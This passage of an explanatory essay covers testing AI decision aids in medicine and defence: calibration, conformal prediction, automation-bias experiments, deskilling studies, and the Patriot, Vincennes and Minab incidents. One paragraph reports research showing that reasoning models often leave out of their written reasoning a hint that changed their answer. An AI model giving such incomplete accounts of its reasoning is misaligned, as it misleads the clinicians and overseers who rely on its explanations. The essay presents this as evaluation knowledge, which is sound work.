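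Many evaluations are weaker than this. For *PulmoX-Net*, a chest X-ray network, clinicians reviewed 100 heat maps, all from images that the network had classified correctly, and still found that 9% highlighted irrelevant artefacts. Heat maps from wrong answers would have been more informative, because a doctor needs the explanation most when the network is wrong. *Explainable artificial intelligence in dental imaging*, a review, found that only 6 of 61 studies had formally compared explanations with marked areas of disease, and that 33 reported no formal review by clinicians.

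Agreement with radiologists also differs from faithfulness to the network. If a pneumonia network relies on the marker in the corner of the film, a faithful heat map will highlight the corner and score badly against the radiologists' outlines. An edge detector might score better by tracing the ribs near the diseased area. A developer therefore needs to test both faithfulness and agreement, and a low agreement score may mean that either the map or the network is bad.

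### Reasons in words

Language models can write out their reasoning, which is easier to follow than a coloured picture. But the text is another output of the network, and it may leave out what determined the answer. In *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think*, Chen, Benton and colleagues (2025) gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint about the answer. When the hint changed the model's choice, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned it in 25% of cases and DeepSeek R1 in 39%. Both models are now old, so the percentages may not hold for current ones.

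A medical equivalent would be a model that copies the suspected diagnosis from a referral letter and then justifies it from the patient's symptoms. The doctor would think the model had confirmed the diagnosis independently. A hospital can test for this by rerunning cases with a different diagnosis in the letter. If the answers change and the written reasons don't mention the letter, the reasons are incomplete.

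Researchers can also try to determine which parts of a network are responsible for a particular behaviour, an approach called mechanistic interpretability, which Cinà and colleagues describe. One way is to switch off a part and see whether the answer changes. This can show cause and effect inside the model more directly than written reasoning can, but a part that responds to fluid in the lungs in the test images might respond to something else in images from another hospital. Researchers therefore need to validate the findings on new data, just as they do the model's accuracy.

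### What a confidence of 95% means

Surgeons in *Exploring clinician interpretability of AI decision support systems for surgical anatomy recognition* complained that heat maps don't show how confident the software is. Most classifiers can produce a confidence score, but it is useful only if it is calibrated, meaning, for example, that about 80% of the answers given with 80% confidence are correct.

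The following example uses invented figures for 1,000 cases.

| Stated confidence | Cases | Correct answers | Share correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 200 | 118 | 59% |
| 80% | 300 | 222 | 74% |
| 95% | 500 | 430 | 86% |

This network is well calibrated at 60% and overconfident above that. The average of the three gaps, weighted by the number of cases, is 6.5 percentage points. This average obscures the most dangerous errors, which occur when the stated confidence is 95%. People are most likely to act without checking at that level, and the network is wrong nearly three times as often as that confidence implies.

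Developers can often correct this without retraining. If *c* is the stated confidence in one of two possible answers, they calculate *z* = ln(*c* / (1 − *c*)), divide *z* by a constant *T*, and convert the result back into a percentage. With *T* = 1.6, the 95% becomes 86%. The same correction turns 80% into 70%, which is slightly too low because one constant can't correct every row exactly.

A calibrated network can still be useless. Doctors in the German mammography study found cancer in 0.75% of the women. A program that gave each woman a 0.75% chance of cancer would have been perfectly calibrated, but it couldn't have distinguished the women with cancer from those without it. Some products give a score instead of a probability. A Transpara examination score of 10 out of 10 meant about a one in twelve chance that doctors would find cancer.

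Confidence scores also become miscalibrated when the share of true cases changes. Suppose developers calibrate a target classifier on a set in which half the objects are hostile. When it gives a probability of 80%, the odds are 4 to 1 that the object is hostile. If only 1 in 100 objects is hostile in use, and each kind of object looks the same as before, the odds fall to 4 to 99, a probability of about 4%, but the crew's screen would still show 80%. For the Air Force recogniser that reported 90% confidence but was right about a quarter of the time, the images had changed too, so correcting for the share of true cases would not have been enough.

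### A list of possible answers

With split conformal prediction, the software gives a list of answers instead of one, and the developers choose how often the list may fail to include the right answer. That limit is guaranteed even if the network's confidence is not calibrated.

Suppose they permit 10% errors and have 99 calibration cases, which played no part in training and whose true answers they know. For each case, they calculate

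*s = 1 − (probability the network gave to the true answer)*

A high *s* means that the network did badly. The cut-off is the 90th smallest of the 99 values. In general, with *n* cases and a permitted error of *α*, the cut-off's position from the smallest value is (*n* + 1)(1 − *α*), rounded up, which here is 100 × 0.9 = 90.

If the cut-off is 0.72, the list for a new patient contains every answer to which the network gives a probability of at least 28%. If the network gives 55% to a harmless lump, 35% to cancer and 10% to healthy tissue, the list contains "harmless lump" and "cancer". If it gives 90% to healthy tissue, the list contains only "healthy tissue".

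If nothing distinguishes the new patient from the 99 earlier ones, the new patient's *s* is equally likely to be in any of the 100 positions when all the values are sorted. In 90 of those positions it does not exceed the cut-off, and the list then includes the true answer. This guarantees a probability of at least 90% however bad the network is, although a bad network produces longer lists.

This assumes exchangeability, which means that shuffling the order of the old and new cases would not change the probability of seeing them. Distribution shift breaks this assumption. If the 99 cases come from one hospital and the new patient from another with a different scanner, the new *s* may be more likely to land near the top, and the true answer will then be missing more often than promised. An enemy can also break exchangeability deliberately by choosing camouflage after seeing the system at work.

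The 90% is also an average over many possible sets of 99 calibration cases. Once a clinic has fixed its set, the true rate is usually between 85% and 94%. More calibration cases narrow this range.

A guarantee that holds only on average over patients is a bigger problem when the disease is rare. Software that answers "healthy" for every mammogram easily meets a 90% guarantee while missing every cancer. Developers can avoid this by calibrating separately on patients with cancer, but they then need 99 women with cancer rather than any 99 women. A stricter guarantee that permits only 1 error in 1,000 takes at least 999 calibration cases of the relevant kind, because with fewer the formula gives a position beyond the end of the list. Failure-free testing also needs many cases to support a claim about very rare errors.

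### Passing the case to a person

A list with two answers, or a low confidence score, gives the software a reason to abstain and refer the case to a person. Using the network from the calibration table, a hospital could choose among these settings:

| Software answers if confidence is at least | Cases answered | Errors among them | Error rate | Cases referred |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1,000 | 230 | 23% | 0 |
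| 80% | 800 | 148 | 18.5% | 200 |
| 95% | 500 | 70 | 14% | 500 |

The software's coverage is the share of cases it answers. Lower coverage usually means fewer errors among those answers, but the total number of errors also depends on how well people handle the remaining cases. At the strictest setting, if doctors get 90% of the 500 referred cases right, they would make 50 errors, bringing the combined total to 120. But the referred cases are probably harder than average. If doctors get only 70% of them right, the total is 220, barely below the 230 errors the software would make alone.

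The best threshold depends on costs. If a wrong answer does *L* units of harm and a referral costs *R* units, the software should refer a case whenever its confidence is below

*1 − R/L*

If an error is 100 times as bad as a referral, the network should refer every case in which its confidence is below 99% to a person. This threshold is valid only if the network's confidence is calibrated and the person gets the referred cases right. An overconfident network will keep cases that it should refer.

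In the trial of IDx-DR, for example, the system detected 173 of the 198 people with diabetic eye disease whom it could assess, but gave no result for another 10 with the disease because their pictures were too poor. If the clinic sends everyone without a result to an eye specialist who finds all ten, it detects 183 of the 208 people with the disease, or 88%. If it sends them home, it detects 173, or 83%. The software is the same in both cases, so a hospital has to check what happens to people who get no result.

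A clinic can usually wait for a second opinion, but a gun crew may have only seconds, and time spent checking one object leaves less for the others. Suppose small drones approach the anti-drone turret at 30 metres per second, and the network first detects them at 900 metres. The soldier has 30 seconds before they arrive and needs 10 to examine each uncertain image. One referral is easy to handle, but if four drones approach together and the network refers them all, the soldier needs 40 seconds, and the drones reach the turret before the soldier has checked the last one.

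The crew could lower the threshold during a mass attack so that the network refers fewer objects. More wrong labels would then reach the soldier as confident answers when the soldier has the least time to question them. When the network is uncertain early on, it is better to collect more information automatically, for example by turning a second camera towards the object, while a person still has time to look at the result.

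### Inputs unlike the training data

Confidence scores are least useful for inputs unlike anything in the training data. A simple classifier shows why. Suppose it learns to distinguish cars from lorries by their length *x* in metres, using vehicles between 3 and 7 metres long, and calculates its confidence in "lorry" as

*1 / (1 + e^(−2(x − 5)))*

The classifier's confidence that an object is a lorry is 98% at a length of 7 metres and practically 100% at 30 metres, the length of a barge. The training data contained no barges, but the formula gives a barge higher confidence than any lorry in that data because a barge is so far from the boundary between cars and lorries.

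Developers therefore often add a separate check that measures how far an input is from the training examples and refers anything too distant. They can set the distance limit by the same counting as in conformal prediction. If they set it at the largest distance among 99 ordinary cases, the check will wrongly refer at most about 1% of similar cases on average. But they can't use this method to estimate how many unfamiliar inputs the check will catch, because nobody has a representative sample of such inputs.

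*OpenMIBOOD* (Gutbrod, Rauber and colleagues, 2025) compared 24 checks on 14 sets of medical images and found that conclusions from large tests on everyday photographs did not carry over. A hospital choosing a check would therefore have to test it on the changes it expects, such as a new scanner or badly positioned patients. *Responsible artificial intelligence in medical imaging*, a review, found that studies of uncertainty were sparse compared with studies of explanations.

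In war, an enemy can target the check. It could send cheap decoys in odd shapes and colours so that the turret refers every one to the soldier, and hide an armed drone among them. It could also disguise an armed drone as an ordinary bird, so that the check detects nothing unfamiliar and the turret does not refer the drone to the soldier.

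## Experiments on the people who use the systems

A network's answer usually goes to a doctor or an operator, who decides what to do about it. This person improves the result only by correcting more of the network's answers than they spoil, and a test of the network alone measures neither. Suppose the network is right in a share *a* of cases, and the person's final decision is right in a share *r* of those cases and a share *w* of the others. The two together are then right in a share

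*A = ar + (1 − a)w*

Suppose a network is right 90% of the time. If a soldier approves every answer, *r* is 100%, *w* is zero, and accuracy stays at 90%. If the soldier instead corrects half the errors and spoils 2% of the right answers, accuracy rises to 93.2%, but if the soldier spoils 10% of them, it falls to 86%. Human approval is a safeguard only if *w* is reasonably high, and in experiments *w* has often been low.

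### Wrong suggestions in radiology

Horowitz and Kahn (2023), in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve*, define automation bias as relying on a decision aid more than its reliability justifies. The opposite is algorithm aversion, which means rejecting an aid's advice in favour of one's own judgement when the evidence favours the aid. The doctors in the Swedish screening trial who followed up so few of the network's flags may have been showing it. So may a fighter pilot described in The War Zone's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations*, who switched off an AI assistant during a Pentagon research test because he was convinced it would endanger him. (He may also have been right.)

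Automation bias leads to two kinds of error, according to *The unintended negative consequences of artificial intelligence use for psychologists*. In an error of commission, a person follows wrong advice despite having information that contradicts it. In an error of omission, a person fails to act because the software did not prompt them.

*Automation Bias in Mammography* (Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 2023) reports the best-known medical experiment. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms on BI-RADS, a standard scale of how suspicious the images look. Each mammogram came with a suggested rating, supposedly from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were all correct, which gave the radiologists a reason to trust the system. Twelve of the next 40 were wrong.

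| Radiologists | Rated correctly when the suggestion was right | Rated correctly when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

Even the very experienced radiologists got fewer than half the mammograms right when the suggestion was wrong. These figures can't be applied to a clinic. Sánchez points out that the experiment used no real AI system, that 12 errors in 40 is far more than a product in clinical use would make, and that no patient depended on the answers. If the rates in the table stayed the same, an inexperienced radiologist would rate about 62% of mammograms correctly with a system that is wrong 30% of the time, and about 77% with one that is wrong 5% of the time. But the rates might change, because people who rarely see a system fail may check it less.

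The table also compares wrong advice with right advice instead of with no advice, so part of the gap comes from the help that right advice gave. *The Influence of Large Language Model-Generated Artificial Intelligence Risk Estimates* has a similar problem. It counted a trainee radiologist's answer as automation bias whenever the answer matched the software's wrong suggestion, so the count includes any mistakes that trainees would have made unaided.

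In *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, nine readers interpreted 20 brain scans both with and without AI. On some of the scans, the AI falsely reported an aneurysm, a bulge in a blood vessel. Inexperienced readers rated these scans as unremarkable in 19 of 30 readings without the AI and in 7 of 30 with it. Very experienced readers did so in 19 of 30 readings both with and without it. This suggests that experience can protect people against some false alarms, but the evidence comes from only a few readers.

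Omissions are harder to notice because nothing appears on the screen. In an experiment Sánchez reviews, ten British breast-screening readers interpreted 60 examinations with and without AI prompts. When the AI had missed a cancer, the readers' median sensitivity was 71% without the AI and 39% with it. The researchers also tracked eye movements, and AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* reports that the readers looked less often and more briefly at the cancers the AI had missed.

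If software flags 90 of 100 cancers, then at those rates an unaided reader would find about seven of the ten it misses, while a reader using the software would find about four. The software would still be worth having if, among the 90 it flags, its prompts led the reader to more than three cancers the reader would otherwise have missed. A hospital can't tell which effect is larger from the software's sensitivity or the reader's.

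The tendency extends to advice from people. Sánchez cites an experiment in which wrong advice made doctors' diagnoses worse by a similar amount whether researchers attributed it to an AI system or to a human expert. A second radiologist who sees the first one's opinion may therefore be a weaker check than one who reads independently, as radiologists do in Germany.

### Biased models with explanations

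Regulators have asked developers to explain their models' outputs partly in the hope that doctors will notice when a model is wrong. *Measuring the Impact of AI in the Diagnosis of Hospitalized Patients* (Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues, 2023) tested whether explanations have this effect on 457 hospital doctors, nurse practitioners and physician assistants in 13 US states. The participants read descriptions of patients with acute respiratory failure, looked at their chest X-rays, and judged how likely pneumonia, heart failure and chronic lung disease were as causes.

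Each participant diagnosed two patients unaided and six with a model's predictions. For three of the six, the predictions came from a model the researchers had deliberately biased. One such model gave a high probability of pneumonia to anyone aged 80 or over. Half the participants also saw heat maps showing what the model had used.

| | Change in accuracy from the unaided 73.0% |
|---|---|
| Standard model | +2.9 points |
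| Standard model with heat maps | +4.4 points |
| Biased model | −11.3 points |
| Biased model with heat maps | −9.1 points |

The heat maps should have shown participants that the model was biased. University of Michigan's *Clinicians could be fooled by biased AI, despite explanations* shows one that highlights the patient's bones, whose low density is a sign of age, instead of the lungs. Some participants still wrongly diagnosed this patient with pneumonia. Jabbour and colleagues estimated the benefit of heat maps with a biased model at 2.3 points (95% interval −2.7 to 7.2). The heat maps may therefore have helped modestly, but even a 7.2-point benefit would not make up for the harm the biased model did.

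Biased predictions reduced accuracy about four times as much as standard predictions improved it. A hospital's model would therefore reduce accuracy overall if it behaved like the biased model for more than about a fifth of patients (2.9 / 14.2) and like the standard model for the rest.

Heat maps also added little when the AI was helpful. The review *Which explainable AI methods in medical imaging are clinically impactful?* describes an experiment in which 35 neurosurgeons read 25 brain scans. Their accuracy was 82.5% alone, 87.7% with the AI's prediction, and 88.5% with both the prediction and a heat map. The gain from adding the heat map was not statistically significant. The surgeons went through the three conditions in order, so some of the improvement may have come from looking at the scans again.

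### Doctors with a language model

*Large Language Model Influence on Diagnostic Reasoning* (Goh, Gallo et al., 2024) reports the trial mentioned earlier, in which GPT-4 alone did far better than doctors who had access to it. Fifty doctors had an hour to work through up to six cases, which came from real patients and had never been published, so the model could not have memorised the answers. Graders who did not know which group a doctor was in gave points for plausible diagnoses, the evidence for and against each one, sensible next steps and the final answer.

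The doctors with GPT-4 scored 2 points higher than those without it, with a 95% interval from 4 points lower to 8 points higher. A large benefit is therefore unlikely, but a useful one is still possible. GPT-4 alone scored 92%, but that figure is uncertain because it comes from three runs on the same six cases. The researchers had also refined the model's instructions over several attempts, whereas the doctors wrote their own. Of the 50 doctors, 29 had never used a language model or used one less than once a month.

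Nobody measured why the doctors gained so little. They may have asked poor questions, or dismissed correct answers that contradicted their first impression. Sánchez suggests another reason, that advice helps most when it is easy to check. A radiologist can inspect a marked region in seconds, but a doctor checking a diagnosis that comes with a fluent written argument has to redo much of the reasoning. This would explain why marking software did well in the colonoscopy trials and GPT-4 did not help here, though the two also differ in many other ways.

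Later trials have changed how doctors and the model work together. *From Tool to Teammate* started from Goh's result and tested a version of GPT-4 that its developers had instructed to collaborate on the diagnosis. *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, from September 2026, tested a model that made suggestions while doctors were still questioning a simulated patient. It mentions an earlier second GPT-4 trial that found a modest improvement, and suggests that the benefit may be larger when doctors have had training in AI or when the software is part of a collaborative routine. It also reports a sign of overreliance. Goh's null result is best read as a finding about giving doctors a chatbot without instruction, as many hospitals had done.

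### Loss of skill

People who work with an aid every day may become worse at working without it. In 2025 Budzyń and colleagues published a study of four Polish clinics that had introduced software to mark possible growths during colonoscopy. The study covered only examinations that 19 experienced doctors performed without the software. The doctors found at least one adenoma in 28.4% of 795 patients in the three months before the clinics introduced it, and in 22.4% of 648 patients in the three months after. Catherine Menon, a computer scientist quoted in Science Media Centre's *expert reaction to observational study looking at detection rate of precancerous growths*, said it was the first study with real-world data that might show such a loss of skill.

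One objection is that the difference could be due to chance. A doctor told The Hospitalist that his own detection rate might vary by 8% or more in so small a dataset. That is true of one doctor, since each performed only about 40 of these examinations in each period. The objection is less convincing for all 19 doctors together, because chance alone would produce a difference as large as the overall one less than 1% of the time.

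The study's design is a bigger problem, because nobody assigned patients or doctors at random. Once the clinics had the software, they used it for only some patients, and the others may have been less likely to have adenomas. The season, the workload or the mix of patients could also have changed. In Science Media Centre Spain's *The use of AI may lead to a loss of skills* (2025), Venet Osmani, a professor of clinical AI, warned against concluding that AI alone had caused the fall.

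A Norwegian trial followed in June 2026. In *Learning and deskilling effects of artificial intelligence in colonoscopy*, Pedersen, Mori and colleagues (2026) had 13 doctors perform 5,013 colonoscopies in three phases: before they had the software, while they used it, and after the researchers removed it. The table gives the share of examinations in which the doctors found a polyp of at least 5 mm.

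| | Before | With the software | After |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 less experienced doctors | 31.9% | 39.5% | 36.3% |
| 6 experienced doctors | 28.3% | 26.7% | 27.2% |

The software helped the less experienced doctors while they had it. Neither group was significantly better or worse afterwards than before, and the 95% intervals exclude a relative fall as large as the Polish one. This is reassuring but does not refute the Polish result. Pedersen and colleagues note that the Polish doctors were still using the software for other patients during the second period, so any loss of skill may have been temporary. The Norwegian trial also left out the smallest polyps, and three of the less experienced doctors performed 25 or fewer examinations in the last phase.

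Even a temporary loss of skill matters if people have to take over when the software fails, as radiologists did in the MASAI trial. An air-defence crew that lets a classifier identify every track could lose skill in the same way, but these studies did not test soldiers.

### Friend, enemy or civilian

Horowitz and Kahn carried out the largest military experiment, a survey of about 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the US, China and Russia. Participants learned to tell their own country's aircraft from an enemy's by a few features, and practised five times. They then identified ten more aircraft, with 7 or 10 seconds for each. After most answers, they received advice from either a human analyst or an algorithm and could change their answer. The researchers decided at random whether the advice was right.

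Participants switched 23% of the time. When the advice came from an algorithm, the likelihood of switching was 20% for those with the least knowledge and experience of AI, 25% for those with somewhat more, and 16% for those with the most. Horowitz and Kahn conclude that a little knowledge makes people overconfident in AI, and that more knowledge corrects this.

The curve combines harmful switches with helpful ones, in which a participant replaced a wrong answer with a right one, so it does not measure automation bias alone. In a separate analysis of people who had done badly in practice, the share of switches that were improvements rose from about 50% to nearly 70% as their background in AI increased. This is better evidence that knowledge helps people tell good advice from bad, although people who know about AI probably differ in other ways too.

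Holbrook, Holman and colleagues (2024), in *Overtrust in AI Recommendations About Whether or Not to Kill*, simulated higher-stakes decisions. Participants saw pictures of civilians, including children, and of the damage a drone strike does, then played the operator of an armed drone. In each round, they briefly saw eight aerial images, each marked with a symbol for enemies or for civilians. One image then reappeared without its symbol, and the participant had to say which symbol it had carried. A robot agreed or disagreed at random. The participant could then change the answer before choosing whether to fire a missile.

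| | 135 students | 423 people online |
|---|---|---|
| Correct at first | 72.1% | 65.0% |
| Changed their identification when the robot disagreed | 58.3% | 67.3% |
| Correct after the robot disagreed | 53.8% | 41.3% |
| Reversed their choice about firing when the robot disagreed | 61.9% | 66.7% |

After a disagreement, the online group did worse than chance. A plain robot that showed its opinion in a text box changed people's minds almost as often as a humanoid that talked and gestured. People were somewhat less willing to change their answer if they had first identified civilians.

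The students had some reason to defer to the robot. The task was hard, the robot said it could process such images (though it also said it could make mistakes), and nobody told the students whether they or the robot had been right. Their only clue that the robot made mistakes was how often it disagreed with them. They were right in 72% of rounds, so a perfect robot would have disagreed in only 28%, but this one disagreed in half. To use that clue, the students would have had to know their own accuracy.

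### Faster plans

Professionals have the same difficulty when the volume of advice grows. In DASH-2, a 2025 US Air Force trial, staff and AI tools planned how to strike given targets with the available aircraft and weapons. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) reports that the staff produced three plans in about 16 minutes and the tools produced ten in about eight seconds. Major General Robert Claude, who described the results, said that not all the AI plans would have worked. He told The War Zone that a plan might, for example, use a weapon with an infrared sensor without allowing for cloud.

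Claude did not say how many plans were faulty, and neither article makes clear whether the tools had learned from data or followed written rules. The developers had only two weeks to build the tools. The errors may be fixable, since the Air Force had reported a sevenfold gain in speed in an earlier trial that year, with no more mistakes than people made.

Claude's answer for now is that a person must check every plan, which uses up much of the time saved. If checking one plan takes two minutes, checking ten takes 20, longer than the staff needed to write three of their own. A commander in a hurry could check only the most promising plan, but would have to catch a subtle error in a plan that looks good, much like the radiologists who saw a plausible but wrong rating.

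### What simulations leave out

Horowitz and Kahn argue that ordinary adults are suitable subjects because fairly junior personnel identify aircraft, and nothing suggests that these personnel would respond to advice differently. It is plausible that both groups have the same basic tendency, but not that it is equally strong in both, because a trained crew has spent months with one system and knows some of its usual faults. The crew also has rules about when to fire, and officers who can object.

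These things might reduce automation bias, while fear, exhaustion, a missile three minutes away and the system's good record might increase it. The advice in both experiments was wrong about half the time, whereas a crew whose classifier errs once in a thousand tracks gets almost no practice at catching errors. Training does not guarantee that a crew will catch them, since the Patriot crews who accepted wrong labels in 2003 were trained.

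Holbrook and colleagues accept that their task does not resemble real target identification and was not especially stressful. They recommend using virtual reality and participants with military, police or emergency medical experience. An armed force could go further by putting its own crews in their usual simulator for a long shift and inserting a few wrong labels without warning. This would measure the effect of training and boredom, but it could not reproduce the fear of being killed or of killing the wrong people.

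### What surveys of trust measure

Asking people whether they trust a system is much cheaper than running such an experiment. These surveys record attitudes, often towards AI in general. In Horowitz and Kahn's survey, 46% of people agreed that AI is on balance more accurate than humans, 43% that it is dangerous and 36% that it is sinister. These answers aren't about a specific product, so they can't show whether a particular classifier works.

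Patients' answers are even less direct evidence of accuracy. In *Public Perceptions of AI in Medicine and Implications for Future Medical Education*, 58% of respondents who had discussed information from AI with their doctor described the doctor's reaction as collaborative or positive, but this doesn't measure whether the information was accurate. The respondents were also a convenience sample, and only 4.4% were under 30. Doctors' ratings have a similar weakness. The review of explanation methods describes a survey in which 97 clinicians gave Grad-CAM heat maps high marks for trust, but rating a heat map doesn't test whether it helps anyone find a mistake.

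Holbrook's experiment shows most clearly why high stated trust is no evidence of trustworthiness. Participants rated the robot's intelligence at around 4 out of 5. The online group rated the robot's ability at the task at 3.8 and their own at 2.9, although they were right 65% of the time and the robot's answers were random.

Stated distrust is no better a guide to what people do. In *Robots in the moral loop*, a field study of advice on military dilemmas, one participant wrote, "I do not trust the morals of a computer." None of those advised by the robot described following it blindly. But people may not know what has influenced them, and the people in Holbrook's simulation changed their minds most of the time. Low use doesn't necessarily show distrust either. The War Zone linked troops' possible distrust of AI to the fact that less than 2% of the Pentagon's workforce used it at work in 2025,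 but lack of access could also explain that figure.

In both military experiments, people who thought more highly of AI, or of the robot, were more likely to follow its advice. A hospital or an army can therefore use a survey of trust to predict whether its staff will ignore a new system or rely on it too heavily. It needs separate evidence of how well the system works to know which of these would be a mistake.

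### Testing remedies

Training is the most obvious remedy. Sánchez describes a trial in which 44 doctors who had completed a 20-hour course on AI solved six cases with a language model. For half of the doctors, the researchers put serious errors into the model's suggestions on three cases, and those doctors reasoned less accurately than the others. The course therefore did not fully protect them, but it may still have reduced the harm, since the trial had no untrained doctors for comparison.

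Another approach is to tell users how reliable the system is. Horowitz and Kahn described some aids as having "undergone extensive testing and training" and others as still in testing. Among participants with perfect practice scores, about 20% switched their answers on the advice of a tested algorithm and 16% on the advice of one still in testing. This was a sensible response to the descriptions, but the researchers had set the accuracy of the advice at random regardless of them, so the extra trust was unwarranted in Jacovi and Miller's sense. Such descriptions are only as informative as the testing behind them, and a seller could use them to gain unwarranted trust.

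An accurate error rate would help users decide how far to rely on a system in general, but it would not show them which answers are wrong. In a press release from RSNA, a society of radiologists, Dratsch suggested showing a probability with each answer, teaching users how the system reasons, and making them feel accountable for their decisions. His experiment did not test any of these ideas, and the first would depend on the probabilities being calibrated.

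A third remedy is to ask for the person's judgement before showing the machine's. This at least preserves a record of what the person thought, and it lets researchers count how often advice changes a right answer to a wrong one. But every participant in Holbrook's experiments judged first, and most still changed their answer when the robot disagreed. Because no group saw the robot's opinion first, the experiments can't show whether judging first helped a little. Judging first may work better for people with good reason to be confident. Participants who kept their answer had rated their initial confidence at about 66 out of 100, compared with about 49 for those who changed it.

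Holbrook and colleagues point to more promising results from Buçinca and colleagues, who reduced overreliance in a meal-planning task with measures that force people to think. Examples of such measures are a compulsory pause before the advice appears and showing advice only on request. They suit a clinic better than a gun crew, which may not have time for a pause. Advice on request also has a drawback in screening, where the software is most useful for cancers that the radiologist does not suspect and so might not ask about.

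An institution can keep measuring the results of whichever remedy it chooses. Sánchez proposes recording how often doctors overrule the software and regularly testing their skill without it, but notes that nobody has yet validated these as safety measures. If doctors almost never overrule the software, it may be excellent, or they may have stopped checking it. A hospital could find out which by inserting a few cases where the software's answer is known to be wrong, as the experimenters did.

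## Accidents and performance after deployment

Researchers planted the errors in those experiments and knew how many there were, but nobody knows how many errors a system makes once it is in service. An investigation of one accident can prove that a failure is possible and show how it unfolded, often in more detail than any trial, but working out how often the failure happens takes a count of failures and a count of uses. If hospitals reported every missed cancer, ten reports would be alarming for software that had read 1,000 mammograms and reassuring for software that had read ten million. Hospitals don't report every miss, however. Near misses are reported even less often, since a soldier who holds fire at the last second, for example, has little reason to fill in a form.

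### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

In the first week of the Iraq war, an American Patriot battery in Kuwait shot down a British Tornado that was returning to base, killing both crew members. Ten days later, Patriot missiles hit a US Navy F/A-18 and killed its pilot, Lieutenant Nathan White. The Washington think tank CNAS (2017) counts these two incidents and blames a complex mix of human and machine failures. According to Arms Control Wonk's *Patriot Performance in Iraq*, the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, examined both and a third, in which an American F-16 fired at a Patriot radar that had locked on to it, without hurting anyone.

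Several failures in a row led to the Tornado's destruction. Patriot's software compared each track's speed, height and course with written criteria for different weapons, and the descending Tornado met those for an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars. The British inquiry found these criteria too broad because they covered many kinds of anti-radiation missile, while the known threat in Iraq would have justified tighter ones. The battery then challenged the aircraft by radio and got no valid reply. It had no working link to other units that might have recognised the Tornado. The crew had about a minute to decide, believed a missile was coming at them, and had been trained to react quickly and trust the system.

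The Defense Science Board's full report is classified, but SpaceNews describes a public summary with similar conclusions. The panel found that Patriot had too much autonomy, its operators should have had a greater role in choosing targets, its systems for identifying friendly aircraft performed poorly, and the battery could not combine its own radar data with data from other sensors. The poor identification did not surprise the panel, because it had already appeared in many training exercises. Nobody had the job of acting on those warnings. The panel wrote that it "remains puzzled as to why this deficiency never garners enough resolve" to produce a robust fix.

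In *Patriot Wars*, Hawley (2017) puts much of the blame on how the Army automated the system. Hawley, an engineering psychologist who led the Army's inquiry into the crews' performance, argues that automation had turned operators into supervisors without giving them the expertise to supervise, and that the whole organisation, not just the crews, trusted the machine uncritically.

Patriot shot down two coalition aircraft in about 41,000 flights during the campaign. That is one per 20,500 flights, but with so few events the underlying rate could plausibly have been anywhere from 1 in 5,700 to 1 in 170,000. Even that range depends on counting by flight, and many aircraft never came near a Patriot battery while others passed several. The Defense Science Board estimated that the batteries had millions of chances to observe a friendly aircraft. With that many chances, a failure too rare to appear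 in any affordable test could still be expected to kill someone.

The same record looks much worse when measured by the share of destroyed objects that were friendly. The Arms Control Association estimates that Patriot shot down nine Iraqi missiles, so two of the eleven objects it destroyed, or 18%, were friendly aircraft. The Army documented 23 Iraqi launches, so the success rate also depends on which missiles Patriot should have tried to stop. All of these figures are correct, and a seller and a critic could each choose the one that supports their case.

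### The *Vincennes*

Giving people more control, the natural remedy after 2003, may not be enough, as the case of the cruiser USS *Vincennes* shows. On 3 July 1988, the ship was fighting Iranian gunboats in the Persian Gulf when Iran Air Flight 655 took off from Bandar Abbas, an airport that served both airliners and military jets. About seven minutes later, the *Vincennes* shot it down, killing all 290 people on board.

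The ship had Aegis, the air-defence system described at the beginning, and the Navy's investigators recovered its recorded data, which showed the airliner climbing and sending a civilian identification code. Crew members in the control room, however, reported that it was descending and identified it as an F-14 fighter. One operator had probably picked up the code of a military aircraft still near the airport. The airliner's track number had also changed when two ships' records merged, so anyone who looked up the old number could have read the altitude of a different aircraft. O'Connor (2026) notes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that later investigations blamed errors by overwhelmed personnel.

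The Patriot crew accepted a wrong classification, but the crew of the *Vincennes* misread largely correct data. Requiring operators to confirm every label might have saved the Tornado, but it would not have saved the airliner, because the operators themselves got the label wrong. Better displays might have helped the *Vincennes* crew in 1988, since Aegis showed height in a way that made a climb hard to see at a glance. Neither system used a neural network, but a learned classifier would leave crews under the same pressure and replace rules that investigators could at least read afterwards.

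### The school in Minab

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war against Iran, missiles destroyed the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in the southern city of Minab. The public evidence doesn't establish that software chose the school, though many people immediately suspected it had because US forces were using Maven, the Pentagon's AI-supported targeting system. The official findings are still secret.

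Reported death tolls range from 156 to about 180. Amnesty International gives 156. Airwars, a group that investigates civilian casualties, spent months identifying victims by name and found 157, including 123 children. It puts the total between 157 and 168, and Iranian state media say 168, according to Associated Press' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a U.S. strike* (2026). Turse (2026), in *Pentagon Report*, gave a figure of at least 175 within two weeks of the strike, and Bloomberg Government's *Iranian Girls School Investigation Near End, Centcom Chief Says* (2026) gave about 180 in May. The Airwars range is based on the most careful work, though nobody has published a complete official list.

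The building had once belonged to the Revolutionary Guard base next door, but it was fenced off and turned into a school more than ten years before the war. The Washington Post (2026) reported in March that the initial US investigation pointed to an American strike, probably caused by an intelligence error on the target list, and The New York Times reported that the targeting data were out of date. A US official later told Associated Press that an analyst had identified the building as a school seven years before the strike, but that the information never properly reached the other agencies, so the people who developed the target did not know.

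Democratic members of Congress say that the investigating officer submitted a first version of the report in April and that Central Command, which runs US operations in the region, has held it since (Egypt Independent). On 26 November, O'Connor wrote that the Pentagon had still not released its findings. President Trump said in June that he had not read the report and did not think the US was responsible.

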